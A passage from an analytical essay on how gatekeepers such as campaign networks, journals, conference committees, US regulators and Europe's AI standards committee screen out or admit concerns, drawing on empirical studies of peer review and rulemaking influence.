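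This is persuasive because the organisations' original objections still applied when they joined, and the most visible change was in who supported the cause. In 2009, the people Carpenter interviewed thought fully autonomous weapons were not in use, and this was still true in 2013. Depleted uranium, which activists said was harming thousands of people in war zones, was arguably still the more urgent problem, but it got no comparable campaign.

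A reader of Carpenter's preview suggested that drone strikes had also brought the subject to public attention, and that campaigners had time to spare after winning a treaty against cluster munitions. The second suggestion is an example of attention shortage. Carpenter replied that many of these factors mattered, but that their effect often depended on how people connected one issue with another. Drones have human operators, for instance, so campaigners had to make the link between drones and autonomous weapons. In 2012 the United States Department of Defense also issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

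Governments first discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the United Nations Convention on Conventional Weapons in 2014. Duck of Minerva's *reversing the gun sights revisited* (2015) credited a well-organised network of campaigners with getting the weapons onto the agenda. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, but by the end of 2025 governments had not agreed on a treaty.

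A campaign can fail to unite even when major organisations support it. In *Targeting Drones*, Nylen (2021) studied activists who opposed armed drones, using 300 campaign documents and 38 interviews. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both worked on the subject, but the network never agreed on a common message. Some groups wanted to ban armed drones, and others wanted governments to use them lawfully. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, a media adviser tried to arrange a joint statement, but the groups could not agree on one for more than a month. Some wanted to call the strike illegal, while the two large organisations hesitated. Nylen also found that smaller groups have some power because they can refuse to work with a larger one whose message they dislike.

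### Whether these were nondecisions

The four conditions for a nondecision give different results for the two main cases.

| Condition | Air pollution in Gary | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody voiced the concern | In the later years, but apparently not in the earlier ones | Yes, from 2004 |
| An identifiable step stopped it | Doubtful, since the company was evasive but no particular refusal explains the delay | Yes, leading organisations declined to join calls for a ban |
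| Someone had the power to admit it | Yes, the city's elected officials | Yes, though governments could also have raised it themselves |
| A comparable concern got through elsewhere | Yes, in East Chicago in 1949 | Yes, landmines and blinding lasers, and later the same cause |

Gary's early silence does not meet the first condition, so Crenson's most striking claim, that a reputation can stop people from raising an issue at all, has the weakest evidence. The objection about non-events applies here too, although the comparison with East Chicago gives him a better answer to it than most researchers have. Gary's water is a clearer case of a step that stopped a concern from advancing. In 1971 the city's new health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, asked the state pollution board to test samples from the river. The board refused because drinking water was the only water it tested for local health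 departments. One of the key officials involved soon took a job with another steel company. Bornstein then got a search warrant, took the samples himself and sent them to a private laboratory, but neither the state nor the federal authorities responded to the results.

Autonomous weapons meet all four conditions, but the nondecision was among governments, which for years did not have to say yes or no because nobody with good access to them had raised the question. When a disarmament organisation hears activists out and says no, it has considered their cause and rejected it, which is a decision. An outsider with a concern about AI could be in the same position as those activists if the only organisations that can reach a standards committee are sympathetic but have full agendas.

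Interested exclusion explains little of this case, because the organisations had nothing to lose from a ban on the weapons, though some may have worried about looking foolish. In 2009 they cited a shortage of attention and also claimed that their screening was sound. The later rush to join does not prove that the screening was wrong, because if organisations follow the best-connected group among them, they can adopt a weak cause as quickly as a strong one.

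### Lost causes that left no trace

Studies of campaigning usually begin with successes such as the landmine treaty, and Carpenter set out partly to correct this. But she could only study lost causes whose supporters were organised enough for a researcher to find. Her research could not include an aid worker who noticed some other danger in 2007, mentioned it to a colleague and let it drop. Crenson's choice of subject has a similar limit. Air pollution had become a national worry by the time he published, so he knew that the neglected problem was real. He could not have made the same comparison for a problem that every city was still ignoring.

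This affects the three explanations unequally. Researchers tend to find causes that had persistent advocates or later succeeded, and both traits make a cause look wrongly excluded. The many weak proposals that an organisation quickly and sensibly rejected leave few records and attract little research, so case studies will make sound screening seem rarer than it is. They will also miss the people whom fear or exhaustion silenced most completely. These two errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

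Carpenter identified autonomous weapons as a neglected issue before Human Rights Watch took it up, so its later success cannot be why she chose it for her 2011 article. Depleted uranium, which she identified at the same time, did not succeed. Two causes are far too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody knows how many others the same organisations declined in those years.

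## Studies that follow ideas after gatekeepers reject them

Scientific journals, research funders and companies that collect suggestions from the public usually keep records of what they turn down. A researcher with access to them can count every rejected item, see who stopped it and at what stage, and find out what became of it. The records also include the weak proposals that case studies miss, so the researcher can see how often gatekeepers were right.

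With one small exception, the gatekeepers in these studies were choosing papers, grants or product ideas rather than deciding on safety concerns. But like a standards committee, they had far more material than they could use and had to judge it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### Fourteen papers that three medical journals refused

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 of them. In all, 808 were eventually published, and the researchers counted the citations to each one.

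The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles. Editors had turned away 12 of them without sending them to outside reviewers, which is known as a desk rejection. Leading journals desk-reject most submissions. *Science* desk-rejects about 80 per cent, according to the University of Vermont.

The result suggests that editors were no better than chance at recognising outstanding work, but it doesn't prove that they are prejudiced against it. The journals accepted so few papers that a random pick of 62 of the 808 would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. Editors desk-rejected more than 700 of the 1,008 manuscripts, so even a random choice would have desk-rejected about ten or eleven of the top 14.

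The journals were better at judging ordinary papers. Siler and colleagues found that desk-rejected articles later received fewer citations than those editors sent out for review. Articles with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations, whether or not the journal accepted them.

Bloom (2014), the *BMJ*'s executive editor, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that her journal chose papers for qualities such as their possible effect on clinical practice, not for their likely citations. She also said that people who blame peer review for every rejection are confusing the specialists' job of checking whether the work is sound with the editors' job of choosing what will interest their readers.

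A standards committee also decides both whether a concern is correct and whether it falls to that committee. A security specialist who reads the water-company engineer's letter and finds a mistake in it has checked whether she is right. If a secretary rules that kept passwords belong to another group, he hasn't checked her claim, so his ruling is no evidence that her concern was weak.

### What reviewers do detect

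Larger studies confirm that expert review is informative. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, even after they controlled for the applicant's earlier record. Because the study covered only funded projects, it shows that reviewers can rank good proposals but not how many good proposals reviewers rejected.

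The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna studied nearly 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, including rejected ones. They took citation counts from Google Scholar, which also covers unpublished papers, so papers that every journal refused stayed in the data. Reviewers' recommendations strongly predicted later citations. But among papers with the same recommendations, those by authors with many earlier publications received more citations than those by authors with few. Either reviewers were harder on established authors, or other economists cited those authors partly because they were well known. If the second explanation is right, citation counts understate the quality of outsiders' work, and a study that relies on them will miss some of the outsiders' good ideas.

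Rejection can also lower a paper's citations by sending it to a journal that fewer people read, which makes the gatekeeper's judgement partly self-fulfilling. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, dealt with this by comparing each rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. On average, rejected papers received 40 per cent as many citations as the median article in that journal. Only 3.8 per cent received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

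A journal of social simulation had a similar record. According to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, papers it rejected that were then published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for its own articles. In these fields, at least, most rejections seem to have been sound.

### Two committees with the same papers

A quicker way to look for mistakes is to screen the same items twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submitted papers at random and had two committees review each paper independently.

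In 2014, two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26 per cent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23 per cent). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. In 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

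The organisers then showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of their answers, they said the paper had been a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right. Not every disputed paper was borderline, however, since the two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers.

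The two committees disagreed more, relative to chance, when the bar for acceptance was higher. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers they singled out as the best, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. A standards committee with 900 comments and time to discuss only a handful is in much the same position.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and these flags are the closest thing in this literature to a safety concern. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced fewer than one match on average, so the flags partly reflected the papers' content. Even so, whether an ethical concern reached the ethics reviewers depended mostly on who had read the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about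 what to flag.

One condition for identifying a nondecision is that a comparable concern was accepted elsewhere. If two groups drawn from the same pool of reviewers disagree this often, one committee's acceptance of a concern that another rejected is weak evidence that anyone's interests affected the outcome. A researcher would need several such pairs, with the rejections occurring mainly where the gatekeeper had something to lose.

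In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, traced 680 of the 1,264 papers rejected that year. Reviewers' scores for these papers correlated weakly (0.22) with later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, though this is partly to be expected because those papers all had fairly high scores. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones.

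Cortes and Lawrence also warned against making consistency the goal. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong. If some mistakes are inevitable, Cortes and Lawrence would rather the mistakes vary between committees, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. This is a good argument for giving outsiders more than one way to get a concern considered.

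The argument also applies to automated screening. *APRES* (2026) describes a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, with language models as the reviewers. The models disagreed less often than the human committees had, especially when the models came from the same family. A committee that used one model to sort its letters would treat similar letters alike, but if the model misjudged a certain kind of concern, it would do so every time.

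According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), no other conference has measured disagreement directly in this way. Huang estimated it for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from its public scores. By this estimate, two ICLR committees would have disagreed on about 20 to 25 per cent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear sign that disagreement was increasing. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat understated the disagreement.

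The rate of false rejections depends heavily on what a researcher counts as false.

| Gatekeeper | What counts as a false rejection | Share of rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical journals | The paper became one of the 14 most cited | 1.5% |
| Ecology journals | It overtook the median article in the journal that refused it | 3.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021 | The other committee would have accepted it | 14.9% |

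A low error rate can also mislead. The medical journals made this mistake in only 1.5 per cent of their rejections, but they rejected all 14 papers. A standards committee with the same error rate could still have rejected the few letters that mattered most.

### Close experts and unfamiliar proposals

Editors normally choose reviewers to suit the paper, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects the paper or the reviewer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by assigning reviewers at random. Their competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease, held at an American medical school, drew 150 proposals. Each of the 142 reviewers, all researchers, scored about 15 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

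Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Those whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved a proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking, on average.

To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues counted how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers preferred slightly novel proposals to those with no novelty, but gave markedly lower scores to the most novel fifth. This evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random. The team controlled for the applicants' publication records and many features of the proposals, but could not rule out that the most novel ideas had poorer prospects.

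Boudreau and colleagues tested whether specialists were marking down their rivals and concluded that the pattern of scores did not fit this explanation. They thought that experts notice more of a proposal's faults, and that people misread very new ideas because they judge them by what they already know. If so, experts in a proposal's field can score it harshly without having any stake in the outcome.

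The engineer's letter could get lower scores for both reasons, since it concerns something new and would probably go to specialists in computer security. Leaving the specialists out would be a poor remedy, because Boudreau and colleagues found signs that experts ranked the best proposals more reliably than larger groups of less expert reviewers. But it is unfair if a specialist scores her letter and a generalist scores a competing one. The committee could reduce this unfairness by giving both letters to reviewers who know their subjects equally well.

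### When too many suggestions arrive

If concerns go missing because gatekeepers are short of attention, gatekeepers should choose differently when they have more to read. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) tested this in *Distant search, narrow attention*, using 922 organisations that had invited suggestions from outsiders and received 105,127 of them. In a summary of the research, *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing*, Dahlander and Piezunka (2014) ask whether organisations that request unfamiliar ideas pay attention to them, and whether the answer changes as more suggestions come in.

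The organisations favoured familiar suggestions, although the usual reason for asking outsiders is to learn something insiders don't know. The more suggestions they had, the more they favoured the familiar ones.

This is the best available test of attention shortage. The organisations had asked for the suggestions, so a general wish to keep outsiders' ideas away is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could also see how organisations behaved as the number of suggestions changed over time. The test is not conclusive, because nobody varied the number of suggestions at random, and a large pile may contain a greater share of poor, unfamiliar ideas. Most of the suggestions were also probably harmless to the people reading them, unlike a complaint about a supplier's product.

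Volunteers may behave similarly. In *Which Problems to Solve*, Haas, Criscuolo and George studied employees who could answer colleagues' questions on an internal website. They argued that people tend to choose problems close to their own expertise, and that the number of other problems waiting also affects their choice.

A shortage of attention therefore affects some concerns more than others. The specialists in the earlier screening example ranked four concerns by what reviewing each would achieve, but real organisations under pressure seem to rank concerns partly by familiarity. This can keep out a new concern even when the benefit of reviewing it would far exceed the effort. A standards body that invites more public comments without adding staff to read them may hear less from people like the engineer. Piezunka gave a similar warning in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine,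 to companies that invite input from everyone.

Exclusion meant to protect someone's interests also becomes harder to recognise. If suppliers send a committee most of its comments, their concerns will be more familiar, and an overloaded secretary may favour them without meaning to help anyone. Comparing the engineer's letter with one that threatens no supplier is then a fair test only if both raise equally unfamiliar concerns.

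### Lotteries and second chances

Some funders no longer rank proposals that all seem good enough. They use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the winners are drawn at random from the rest. The British Academy introduced one in 2022 for its small research grants of up to £10,000, partly to reduce its assessors' workload. About 60 per cent of applications pass the quality check and enter the draw.

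After the British Academy began awarding grants partly by lottery, applications rose by about 70 per cent, to more than 1,100 in a round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Times Higher Education reported in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that many more scholars from ethnic minorities applied and won. The Academy's chief executive said that people who lost the draw accepted the result more readily.

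These figures suggest that a lottery can attract people who expected to lose under the old system, but they do not show that it funds better research. Assessors still have to check every application, so the extra applications use up some of the time the lottery saves. A very unusual proposal can also fail the quality check and never reach the lottery.

A lottery would suit a standards committee that receives more letters deserving a hearing than it has time to hear. It would prevent the chairman from choosing among them in his employer's interest. But a simple draw would give a letter about a misleading manual the same chance as one about a possible catastrophe, so the committee would have to weight the draw or deal with the gravest concerns separately.

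A lottery also makes it easier to learn what happens to good proposals that lose. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues studied a funding lottery that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. Because chance decided who won, they could compare winners and losers as in a medical trial. They found no clear difference in publications or citations, but they followed only 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

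Another remedy is to let one person or group admit an item that others would refuse. In its 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule admitted 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected, while four that one committee had accepted were rejected under the exception. The experiment increased reviewers' work by about 10 per cent.

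The journal *Obstetrics & Gynecology* tried a version that took less work, in which a member of the editorial board could veto a planned desk rejection and have the manuscript sent for review. In a study presented to the Peer Review Congress, its staff reported that the journal generally still rejected these manuscripts after review. That suggests the editors were screening well, but the study covered few manuscripts and had no comparison group. The veto may nonetheless have been worthwhile, because under the screening rule a review can be worth the effort even if most of the items reviewed turn out to be weak.

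The second opinion was also more independent in the NeurIPS scheme than in the journal's. The NeurIPS committees did not know that anyone else was reading the paper, whereas the board member was responding to the editors' proposal to reject it. The journal's staff acknowledged that this might have made the board member more likely to agree. A standards body that wanted a second reader for the letters it sets aside would do better not to tell that reader what the secretary had decided.

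### What citations miss

Citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers. They are an imperfect measure of quality, and they would be a much worse one for safety warnings. Suppose a supplier hears about the engineer's letter and quietly changes its agent to delete old passwords. Her warning has achieved everything she wanted, but nobody has an accident to report or a reason to cite her.

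If the supplier changes nothing and no attacker exploits the weakness for ten years, her concern will look groundless even though it was sound. People can easily recognise a false rejection only when an accident follows it. For the gravest dangers that would be far too late, and for rare ones a committee could be wrong for decades without finding out.

Researchers can follow rejected papers because authors usually submit them to another journal. Even so, about 200 of the 1,008 medical manuscripts never appeared in print, and Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the papers that NeurIPS had rejected. The engineer may have only one committee to write to. If it sets her letter aside and she gives up, her concern has no later history for researchers to study.

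A standards body could copy the NeurIPS design by picking a tenth of its incoming letters at random and asking a separate group to sort them without knowing how the secretary had sorted them. That would show how often the outcome depends on who reads the letter, but not which reader was right.

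## Studies of who shapes policy before a draft is published

Before a US federal agency issues a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. The draft, comments and final rule are public, so political scientists can compare what people asked for with what they got. But the agency may spend months or years writing the draft, and much less of that work is on the public record.

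### Comments on a published draft

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

Other studies have found less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that the earliest studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence. Recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments, it adds, have found at best weak links between what people request and what final rules contain. It also summarises work by Alexander Love, who examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment,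 it made no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, so that the rule will survive a court challenge.

All these studies start from the published draft, which may be why they disagree. A company that got what it wanted while officials were writing the draft has little left to ask for. It may send a short letter of support, and the agency will then change nothing. A researcher who compares the draft with the final rule will conclude that the company had no influence.

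### Before the draft appears

Agencies sometimes publish an advance notice that describes a rule they are considering and asks for comments before they draft it. Researchers can use those comments to identify who was active early. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) covers 36 Department of Transportation rules that began this way and almost 500 comments. Early commenters influenced the content of later rules and helped to stop rules they did not want.

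Before a draft is published, some people talk to officials privately as well as submitting written comments. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Susan Webb Yackee studied these conversations for 19 transport rules, on subjects such as hazardous cargo and school bus safety. A telephone survey reached 133 people who had commented on the advance notices. Of the 126 who answered a question about contact with officials outside the comment process, 49 said they had been in touch, most of them face to face.

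Yackee's team then recorded whether each rule had moved towards more or less regulation by the time the agency published a draft or dropped the rule, and whether the commenter had wanted that. With political intervention held constant, commenters who had private contact had an estimated 82 per cent chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 58 per cent for those who had none.

That is a large difference, but the measure records only the direction in which a rule moved, so a manufacturer who wanted one clause removed counts as successful if the agency removed a different one. Everyone who wanted less regulation in the same rule also succeeded or failed together, so the 126 people provide much less evidence than 126 independent cases would. The people who talked to officials were also not chosen at random. Those with stronger arguments may have been more willing to call, or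 officials may have called people they already agreed with. Advance notices are also unusual. Between 1995 and 2006, agencies began 647 rules with one and issued 6,146 final rules.

Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules. Among people who had commented on those seven, private contact raised the estimated chance of success from 43 to 84 per cent, compared with a rise from 64 to 82 per cent for the rules that agencies completed. Yackee sees this as some support for Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecision-making, but calls it suggestive because the evidence comes from only 41 people.

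Government bodies made ten of the 20 private contacts on the withdrawn rules, businesses made only four, and others made six. Across the whole study, state transport departments made many of the private contacts, and government participants rated their own influence higher than businesses rated theirs. Some of the outsiders who stopped these rules may have been state engineers who would have had to carry them out.

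Business plays a bigger role in two larger studies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which lobbyists can also approach, reviews important rules before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, most of the comments detailed enough to sway officials came from the companies the rules would bind, which also dominated informal meetings with the agency. This shows who took part, but a company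 can attend many meetings without persuading officials.

### Why early influence is hard to see

Once an agency publishes a draft, courts expect it to keep the material it receives in a public file. Many departments also restrict private contacts after publication, and the Department of Transportation requires a summary of any that occur. When Yackee wrote, no similar restrictions applied while officials were preparing the draft.

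An omission from the draft is also hard to fix, because courts often criticize a final rule that goes beyond the draft's scope. Suppose an agency is writing a rule on AI agents in waterworks, and a supplier persuades officials to leave out any requirement on stored passwords. An engineer at a water company can point out the omission in a comment on the draft, but the agency then has a legal reason not to add the requirement, and nothing in the public file shows that officials ever considered one.

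### Interviews and news reports about AI

No study of AI policy has yet measured early influence as directly as the transport studies did, but some researchers have asked people who follow the subject closely. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Their concern was regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense.

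| Channel of influence | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried that capture would leave AI unregulated, produce weak rules or push some policy goals at the expense of others. People close to policymaking may know about meetings that left no public record, so their answers are a good guide to where researchers should look. But 15 experts mentioning agenda-setting and 13 mentioning advocacy doesn't show that agenda-setting is more powerful. An expert who sees a weak rule may also infer that industry must have set the agenda, without having seen it happen.

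Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and officials taking jobs in industry, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, followed by breaches or contentious readings of existing law. The most frequent argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation.

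How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on where the articles came from. Researchers shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum's articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The team also selected Reuters headlines partly by searching for words such as "OpenAI", "Nvidia" and "Musk", which made reports about companies more likely to be included.

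Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common until they discussed the article. The discussions resolved both oversights and disagreements about what a mechanism meant. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation.

Their study does not confirm what most of Wei's experts said about agenda-setting, because the list has no separate entry for it. The closest entry is private meetings. News reports are also a poor source of evidence on agenda-setting, since journalists can report that a company attacked a proposal but seldom hear of proposals that officials dropped before announcing them.

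### Concerns that officials mention but do not act on

A concern can also fail by being acknowledged in general terms but left out of specific proposals. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 US federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, well before today's systems existed. Their general statements gave ethics a striking amount of attention, but most of the problems and solutions they discussed were traditional ones, such as research funding, access to data, skilled workers and military competition. Nearly all the calls for public participation also came to little, because the concrete recommendations mostly named experts from industry or government.

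Privacy, transparency and trust received significant attention, while fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Schiff suggests that privacy benefited because officials believed technical fixes were available, and that measures against inequality conflicted with widely accepted values in American policy. If so, a concern can stay on the list of problems for years without becoming an option that anyone can adopt. The engineer would do better to propose a test for stored passwords than to ask the government to make AI agents trustworthy.

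The same pattern could arise if groups kept out concerns that threatened their interests, for example if companies accepted ethics in an introduction but resisted it in a requirement. Published documents alone cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record who removed what.

### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. The government's page for the request, run by the research coordination office NITRD, lists 10,068 responses. According to the page, the plan would define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Anyone could reply that AI was developing too fast, but that would not answer the question, because the administration had settled much of the agenda before it received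 any comments.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort the responses and the finished AI action plan by topic. Individuals had strong concerns about AI's effect on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) reported that industry was delighted when the plan came out in July 2025.

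This is good evidence that the plan and the industry agreed, but the administration's question suggests that they agreed beforehand. IAPP's *AI in every home* notes that the plan promised faster permits for data centres and chip factories, partly by cutting environmental regulation. This went further than commenters had suggested, so their comments can hardly explain it. Comparing topics also cannot show whether people got what they wanted, because two people who both write about "security" may want opposite things.

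Some safety concerns did reach the plan. Although Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* called the plan a handout to powerful technology companies, it acknowledged that some of the experts' messages had reached the White House, including the need to keep developing ways to evaluate AI. This doesn't show whether the comments persuaded anyone or whether the administration already wanted more evaluation.

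Companies can prevail in a consultation without outnumbering everyone else. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three earlier consultations: an American request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian paper on responsible AI, and a Colombian plan for adopting AI.

| | Public comments | Individuals | Firms or private sector | Universities and research bodies |
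|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Australia | 447 | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| Colombia | 73 | 1% | 25% | 58% |

None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not appear responsive to the comments. Australia also held roundtables and a virtual town hall but released no details of who took part. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare what was said there with the written submissions.

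A California working group was more open about how it handled comments. It published a draft on advanced AI in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarised the responses and explained how the group had used them. It did not attribute comments to named people, so readers can see how the group treated an argument but cannot trace a particular organisation's request.

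### Technical knowledge or a stake in the outcome

AI companies can reasonably reply that officials listen to them because of their knowledge of the systems. Officials who don't understand the systems may write a rule that fails to reduce a danger or demands something impossible. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Yackee found that people who had private contact with transport officials were also more likely to share data or scientific studies and to suggest wording for the rule. The informational defence of gatekeepers also rests on their expertise.

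The people who understand a technology often have a stake in how it is regulated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this point about policymakers who turn to dominant technology companies because they recognise their own ignorance. A supplier's engineer may accurately tell officials how an agent stores passwords and, in the same meeting, exaggerate the cost of deleting them.

Tran and colleagues used 2,664 comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI to test whether companies' comments contain a lot of evidence, as one might expect if companies were simply the best source of it. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. There was no statistically reliable evidence that businesses were more likely than other organisations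 to cite their own work.

That weakens the companies' reply, at least for written comments. But citations are a poor measure of some kinds of knowledge. A company may be the only one that knows how its unreleased model fails, and it has no published article to cite. It may also prefer to tell officials in private. The sample also omits any subject that officials asked about and then dropped, because Tran and colleagues included only proceedings that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

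Better evidence would come from cases in which the people with the most at stake are not the people who know the most. An AI company knows more than almost anyone about how its model behaves in a test, but it has no special knowledge of whether federal law should override state law. Many organisations asked for federal law to override state law in their comments on the Action Plan, according to a round-up by Just Security. If officials follow companies as readily on that question as on test methods, technical knowledge is probably not why they follow them.

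Researchers could also compare how officials treat people with the same knowledge but different interests, such as a supplier's engineer and an independent tester who has examined the same agent and reached the opposite conclusion. Or an agency could remove the names from a sample of submissions and have a second group of officials judge them, as the medical school did with research proposals. If a company's suggestions did well only when its name was attached, its status or connections would be a more likely explanation than its evidence. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) designed a related test for rulemaking, using plagiarism-detection software to see whether lobbyists who used to work for agencies get more of their wording into final rules.

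To study influence before publication, researchers would also need the agency's early drafts and a record of whom it met and what they supplied. Yackee warns that people may tell officials less if the record is public, and suggests that some privacy may be acceptable early on. An agency could keep the record private while it writes and release it with the draft. Officials could then talk frankly with the supplier, and the engineer would learn, in time to object, that someone had asked officials to leave out passwords.

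## The record of who writes Europe's AI standards

The committee that drafts Europe's AI standards keeps agendas, minutes and successive drafts. Researchers who study early influence need records like these, but outsiders are not allowed to read them. The two fullest public accounts of the committee disagree about who its members are. One is *Bias baked in*, an investigation published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group. The other is the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

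The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, employment or critical infrastructure, and leaves the details to standards. For example, providers have to reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't specify what that level is. Most companies will probably adopt whatever answer the harmonised standard gives, because systems that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act.

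### From request to official citation

The process starts when the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards on a list of subjects. It first did so for AI in May 2023 and amended the request in June 2025. If the Commission leaves a subject out, CEN and CENELEC can still write an ordinary standard on it, but following it brings no presumption of compliance. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and referred their makers to a code of practice instead.

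CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Experts in its five working groups write the drafts by consensus and speak for themselves or their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and cast the votes. Each delegation follows a position agreed in its country's "mirror committee", whose members usually pay a fee to the national standards body.

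Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public enquiry. Anyone may comment through a national body, and the working group then decides what to do with the comments. The national bodies vote on the draft during the enquiry and normally vote again on the revised text.

The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. It can refuse the standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

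EU law recognises four organisations that represent groups with little voice in standards bodies: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment, and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can take part throughout the standards process but have no vote.

| Step | Who can add a topic | Who can block one | What the four organisations can do |
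|---|---|---|---|
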